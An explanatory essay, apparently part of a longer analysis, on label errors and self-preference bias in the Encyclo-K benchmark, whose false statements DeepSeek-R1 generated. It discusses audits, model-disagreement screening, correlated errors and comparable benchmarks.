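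Recognising its own style would not necessarily help DeepSeek-R1 on Encyclo-K, because every statement it wrote for the benchmark is labelled false. A model that favours its own prose when grading essays will give itself better marks, but here the same bias would make DeepSeek-R1 accept more false statements and lose points. It would gain only if it had somehow learned to associate its style with errors.

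ByteDance's models could instead have an advantage, because one of them transcribed the true statements from the screenshots. A related model might assign this wording a higher probability and so be more likely to accept the true statements. But the advantage is probably small, since the false versions keep most of the same wording.

DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to benefit from its own labeling errors. For example, if it mislabels a statement because it wrongly treats 0 as never a natural number, it will probably repeat the error in the test and be marked correct, while a model that gives the right answer loses the point.

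The size of this advantage depends on the number of label errors. By the earlier estimate, an expert would lose about 1.5 points if 3% of the false statements were really true, so DeepSeek-R1's advantage over that expert would be at most about 1.5 points. That could reverse the order of two models with close scores, but it is too small to explain the 13-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 has the higher score. Later DeepSeek models may share some of these mistaken beliefs if DeepSeek trained them on similar data.

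### When a test is built to fool one model

A generating model can also be at a disadvantage, because some researchers make tests harder by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the researchers keep only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, although they did equally well on the full set.

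Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that filters out easy examples, and ran it with 18 different "adversary" models, the models used to decide which examples are easy. The filtered tests were harder for other models too, and stronger adversaries lowered scores more.

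They also looked at two datasets, ANLI and AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote while testing them on a model they were trying to fool. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and AdversarialQA tests reading comprehension. In these smaller experiments, using a stronger model as the adversary again lowered scores broadly, but the adversary's own scores fell disproportionately, so ranking it against other models on such a test would be unfair.

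Encyclo-K largely avoids this penalty because it has no such filter. But DeepSeek-R1 had to select errors that would be difficult to notice, and it may have selected ones that are unusually hard for it to detect. This would select against DeepSeek-R1 much less strongly than removing every statement it got right.

DeepSeek-R1's place in the results doesn't show which effect is stronger. It scored about two points above OpenAI's o1 and one point below the later DeepSeek-V3.1. Both gaps are plausible with no bias, or with an advantage and a disadvantage that cancel out.

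### The missing experiment

Liang and colleagues could measure the bias by having several models write false versions of the same true statements, so that only the author of the errors varies. They might give the Encyclo-K prompt and 2,000 true statements to DeepSeek-R1 and one model each from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance. Each model would then judge all four sets of false statements, unlabeled by author and mixed with the same true ones.

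Comparing a model's score on its own statements with its score on the others is not enough, because some models write easier errors. In this invented example with two models, the figures are the shares of false statements that each one correctly rejects:

| Tested model | False statements by A | False statements by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 60% |

Model A does 10 points better on its own statements, and B does 10 points worse on its own. Neither is biased. A's errors are easier for both models to find, and A is better at finding errors. To cancel out both differences, researchers can average the two scores that models got on their own statements and subtract the average of the other two:

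(80 + 60) / 2 − (70 + 70) / 2 = 0

If B had instead scored 66% on its own statements, the result would have been 3 points in favour of the generating models. With 2,000 statements from each model, chance would typically move this figure by up to 2 points either way, so the experiment could detect a bias of 3 points but probably not a bias of 1 point.

An advantage for the generating model could come from style or from the model making the same mistakes when it writes statements and when it judges them. To tell which, researchers could have a specialist check the statements that only the generating model rejects, since these are the most likely to be true statements labeled "false". If the advantage disappears once those labels are corrected, shared mistakes explain it better than style does.

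The same design would work for the true statements. Researchers could have vision models from several companies transcribe the same screenshots, then check whether ByteDance's models do better when a ByteDance model did the transcribing. This would take little work, because Liang and colleagues have already found and captured the passages by hand, which was the slow part.

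## How can the labels be checked without having experts write every question?

Checking a label takes an expert less time than writing a question, because the expert already has the statement, DeepSeek-R1's reason for calling it false, and the textbook statement it is paired with. At ten minutes each and almost $100 an hour, the rate in GPQA's budget, checking all 21,494 false statements would still cost about $360,000, three times as much as GPQA. Cheaper methods either select a few statements for experts to read or produce statements that need less checking.

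### Auditing a sample

In an audit, experts read a random sample and count the wrong labels. If they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which is how the review of 200 statements gives 1.5%. A bound of 0.5% takes about 600 statements and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000, because a collection with those error rates would produce an error-free sample only 5% of the time:

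0.995^600 ≈ 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

At ten minutes per statement, the smaller audit would cost about $10,000 and the larger about $50,000. Experts would probably find some errors. If they found six in 600 statements, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

The bounds also hold only if the experts notice every wrong label. The organisers can test this by planting some true statements labelled "false" in the sample. If the experts miss a fifth of these, a bound of 0.5% becomes about 0.6%. Experts should also judge each statement before they see its label and the recorded reason, since they could abandon a correct doubt after reading a confident explanation.

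A random sample of the whole collection reveals little about the small disciplines:

| Discipline | False statements | Expected in a sample of 600 | Upper bound if none is mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5,297 | 148 | 2.0% |
| Medicine | 3,148 | 88 | 3.3% |
| Law | 810 | 23 | 12% |
| Philosophy | 255 | 7 | 35% |

Taking about 55 statements from each of the 11 disciplines instead would give every discipline the same bound, 5.3%. But the bound for the whole collection would rise to 1.3%, because all the remaining errors could be in science, which supplies a quarter of the false statements. Auditing 100 statements per discipline seems a reasonable compromise. It would lower each discipline's bound to 3% and take about 180 hours.

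The true statements need their own audit, in which experts have the textbook open and look for lost conditions and copying errors.

### Sending experts the statements that models dispute

Auditing a sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it corrects only the errors in that sample. If 1% of the false statements are mislabelled, the collection contains about 215 such errors, and a sample of 600 will contain about six of them.

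To find more labelling errors, researchers can have several strong models judge every statement without seeing its label, and send experts only the statements on which the models agree with each other but not with the label. For example, if "Five colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ" is labelled false but three models accept it, an expert should check it. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, used a more cautious version. Two models screened all 1,100 candidate items, and an item was flagged if either model objected. A human reviewer then inspected the 266 flagged items and made every decision about what to keep.

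This method misses a mislabeled statement if the checking models make the same mistake as DeepSeek-R1, because their answers will match the wrong label and no expert will review the statement.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake when judging claims. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the rate of shared errors is:

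p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 for models' yes-or-no answers. With that figure, the formula gives the share of mislabelled statements that two models would flag:

| Share of mislabelled statements that each model wrongly rejects | Flagged if both must dispute the label | Flagged if one is enough |
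|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 22% | 58% |

The second row may be closer to the truth for Encyclo-K, because its label errors are true statements that a capable model took to be false, or at least failed to recognise as true. Other models are likely to struggle with them too.

Sending a statement to the experts when either model's answer differs from its label catches more errors than requiring both to differ, but it gives the experts more to read. If each model wrongly classifies 10% of the correctly labelled false statements as true, the experts would have to read about 3,600 of those statements under the first rule and about 700 under the second.

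Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. They tested 15 models from five families, using probes that read a model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Shared errors depend heavily on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate checker usually helps more than one from a different company.

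*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In one set of results, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

DeepSeek-R1 would be a poor checker because it would be checking its own judgments. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit that generates exam questions about multiple sclerosis scans, used the same family of models to write and judge its questions. The paper therefore treats a pass as a sign that a question is consistent with its stored source, not that it is clinically correct.

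Another way to choose statements for review is to pair each claim with its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues do this, for instance, with the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so this check can find errors without labels. If two models accept both claims, both have made the same error.

In Encyclo-K, an altered statement may also still be true, in which case models are right to accept both it and the original. When several strong models accept both, an expert can determine whether they all missed an error or there is none. But this check can't detect a mislabelled altered statement if the models wrongly reject it and accept the original, because their answers then match the labels.

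### Looking for odd patterns in the scores

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, search for faulty questions using only a record of which models answered which questions correctly. If a benchmark's average score measures a single ability, models with high averages should do better on every question than models with low ones, and results on any two questions should be positively correlated. A question that breaks this pattern may be faulty.

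A mislabelled statement can give weak models a higher score than strong ones. For example, the four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any planar map, so "five colours are enough" is also true, but a benchmark might label it false because the number was changed. A weak model may associate the theorem with the number four and reject the statement, which earns it a point. A strong model that applies the theorem correctly accepts the statement and loses the point.

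Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real faults. For comparison, earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K as invalid, so a question picked at random there would have about a 9% chance of having a known fault.

Some of these faults resemble faults that Encyclo-K's method can introduce. In a Thai exam, software misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3, which removed the right answer from the options. Some MMLU questions on clinical knowledge asked for the "second most common" cause of something without naming a place or year.

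Truong and colleagues included ambiguous wording and grading faults in the 84%, as well as wrong answer keys. On GSM8K, for example, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Models answer Encyclo-K questions with a letter, so it should have fewer grading faults of this kind.

The method takes little work if the results already exist. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and Liang and colleagues have 58 sets of results from 12 organisations. However, about a quarter of those results are no better than guessing, and each question's score depends on about nine statements. A single label error often leaves the right option unchanged, so it may not affect the scores. Collecting 58 sets of judgements on single statements would work better, but it would take about 2.5 million answers.

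Statistical flags also miss shared errors. If the strongest models all agree with a wrong label, they are marked correct and the pattern looks normal. Some flags will also be false alarms, because Encyclo-K tests more than one ability. A model that is strong in Chinese literature but weak overall could do well on statements that the leading American models get wrong. Calculating the correlations separately for each discipline and language would reduce these false alarms.

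Truong and colleagues also tried having a model review questions before the experts did. OpenAI's o1 received the question, the answer key and several models' responses, and had to explain any fault it found. They report 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions. About 30 of those were invalid, and precision can't equal 98% with 30 or fewer correct flags, so the figure may mean that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right. The result is also weak evidence that o1 can find wrong labels, since 28 of the 30 faults were in the grading and only one was a wrong answer key.

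### Giving both kinds of statement the same style

Researchers could remove the difference in style between the textbooks and DeepSeek-R1 by having DeepSeek-R1 reword each true statement and then make the false version from the reworded text. The two statements would then differ only where the error is. Rewording would also make it harder for a model being tested to succeed by remembering the textbook's exact sentences.

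Paraphrasing the true statements takes one more model call per statement, but the bigger drawback is that it makes the labels less reliable, because the textbook only supports the original wording. If rewording made 1% of the true statements false, about 215 statements would be wrongly labelled "true". An audit would then have to cover machine-written text under both labels.

Giving true and false statements the same style would not remove cues that come from the errors themselves, such as an added "only", so a blind baseline would still be necessary. *MS-Exam-Gen* runs a similar check with a simple classifier that predicts the right option from features such as its length. It trains the classifier on all topics but one, tests it on the remaining topic, and repeats this for each topic.

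The toolkit also rejects questions whose answer can be guessed from its length. For its hardest type, the right option can't be the only longest one and can exceed the others by at most two words. Liang and colleagues could similarly limit the difference in length between twins, and a program could easily enforce that limit.

### Requiring the book to contradict the statement

Requiring the source passage to contradict the false statement would exclude cases like "five colours are enough", which is compatible with the original. FACTOR enforced such a requirement on single sentences, using a model trained to detect contradictions.

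For Encyclo-K, a program could first mark the words that differ between the original statement and its altered twin. A model other than DeepSeek-R1 would then quote the part of the original that rules out the altered claim, or reject the pair if it found none. An annotator could check the quotation. This is easier than judging whether a statement about matrices or contract law is true, because the annotator only has to decide whether two given texts can both be right. Technical passages will still sometimes need an expert.

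Many pairs would probably fail, but even if half the false statements failed, nearly 11,000 would be left. That is enough to fill the 5,038 standard questions without using any one statement very often.

The rule does not help when the book is wrong or follows only one of several conventions. If an old biology textbook gives the number of human chromosomes as 48 and DeepSeek-R1 changes it to 46, the new statement contradicts the book but is true. The rule also favours changes to numbers, names and dates, which contradict the original more clearly than a faulty argument does. The resulting test would have more reliable labels, but it would test less reasoning and might be easier.

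### Using wrong answers that people wrote

Existing multiple-choice tests contain many false claims that no model wrote. *Pushback in a Haystack*, an October 2026 study of how models respond to users' factual errors, built its statements from MMMLU, OpenAI's translated version of MMLU. A program completed questions such as "Beijing is the capital of ..." with each of the four options, making one true statement and three false ones. This produced 35,120 statements from 1,756 questions, each in five languages.

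The filtering started with 3,423 MMLU questions that had a blank to fill or a sentence to complete. A limit of 500 characters per statement reduced these to 3,238. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed questions with options that make no sense alone, such as "None of the above", and questions that ask which answer is "most" likely, since the other answers might also be partly true. This left 2,541 questions. Checks for consistency across the languages reduced these to 1,756, about one in eight of all MMLU questions.

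These statements avoid two of Encyclo-K's problems. They are short and usually make a single claim, and the true and false versions of a sentence differ only in the option. People also wrote the false options intending them to be wrong, so the labels don't depend on a model's mistaken beliefs.

The labels depend on MMLU's answer key, though, which the study assumes is right. Each wrong answer in the key causes two label errors, because the false option it marks as right is labelled "true" and the real answer is labelled "false". MMLU's questions have also been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. With three false statements for each true one, a model that always answers "false" would score 75%, unless the test used only one false statement per question.

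Hindi speakers on the team found that MMMLU's Hindi, though translated by humans, read like an old machine translation and was sometimes ungrammatical. In a blind comparison of 50 examples, a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the votes and an edited version of the original got 38%. The team used the Gemini translation.

### SuperGPQA's middle course

*SuperGPQA* (2025), the test covering 285 graduate disciplines, used experts at the beginning and end of the process and cheaper labour in between. The experts, who had or were studying for a PhD, chose the sources and supplied screenshots of the original questions. Undergraduate and master's students turned these into multiple-choice questions and added wrong options. Programs removed badly formatted questions, and seven models then answered the rest.

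Questions went back to the experts partly because of how the models answered them. A question was highly suspicious if several models chose the same wrong option. Experts re-solved the suspicious questions with full access to the web and reported spending more than 30 minutes on each. Reviewing only these questions takes much less expert time than fully reviewing all 26,529 in the final set.

Agreement between models is more informative in SuperGPQA than it would be for single Encyclo-K statements. SuperGPQA questions have nearly ten options on average, so two models making unrelated mistakes would choose the same wrong option only about one time in nine. Two models that are both wrong about a true/false statement always give the same answer.

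The SuperGPQA team also saw how models come to share errors. Some annotators, including experts, had confirmed their answers on exercise websites, where many of the answers were wrong. Leading models often gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, presumably because they had trained on those websites. If a benchmark takes its answer key from such a site, the models will agree with the key and nothing will look suspicious. The team spent a lot of time correcting the mistake.

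Two more lessons from SuperGPQA apply to Encyclo-K, which has some of the same authors. SuperGPQA's student annotators were bad at judging whether generated wrong options were actually wrong. Leading models of the time also had trouble writing suitable wrong options for questions that ask which statements are correct, and Liang and colleagues later gave DeepSeek-R1 a similar task. SuperGPQA also required annotators to name the country when a question depended on its laws, a rule that would have improved many of Encyclo-K's legal statements.

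Encyclo-K could use the same division of labour without starting again. Models would flag suspicious statements, and experts would read those along with a random sample of about 600 that no model had flagged. Only the random sample could reveal errors that the models share. The team should not copy SuperGPQA's last step, which used the models' answers to remove easy questions, because that step tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys.

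### Correcting errors after release

Liang and colleagues say in the guide to their repository that a small number of errors may remain. They ask users to report errors on the project's GitHub Issues page, giving the question's identifier and the statement's number, and they promise corrections and long-term maintenance. A mirror of the repository from April 2026 shows six commits (saved sets of changes) and no numbered releases.

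Relying on users costs almost nothing and brings in specialists whom the makers could not have hired. It also suits a benchmark made from statements, because correcting or deleting a statement keeps that error out of every question set generated afterwards. In an ordinary benchmark, the makers must find and repair each affected question.

However, the errors users report will not be a fair sample. Developers have most reason to examine the questions their own model got wrong, so they are more likely to report wrong labels that lowered its score than ones that raised it. Users also need evidence to report an error, and the paper doesn't name the textbooks. Publishing the title, edition and page number for each statement would let a specialist check it against the source in a few minutes.

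Corrections can change results when scores are close. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, and that removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second among the models compared. Each corrected version of a benchmark therefore needs a number, which developers should report with their scores. *MisleadQA* runs all its evaluations on a fixed version 1.0.0 for this reason. Changing one label in Encyclo-K can leave a question with no right answer, so its makers would also have to rebuild the options of some questions and retest the models on them.
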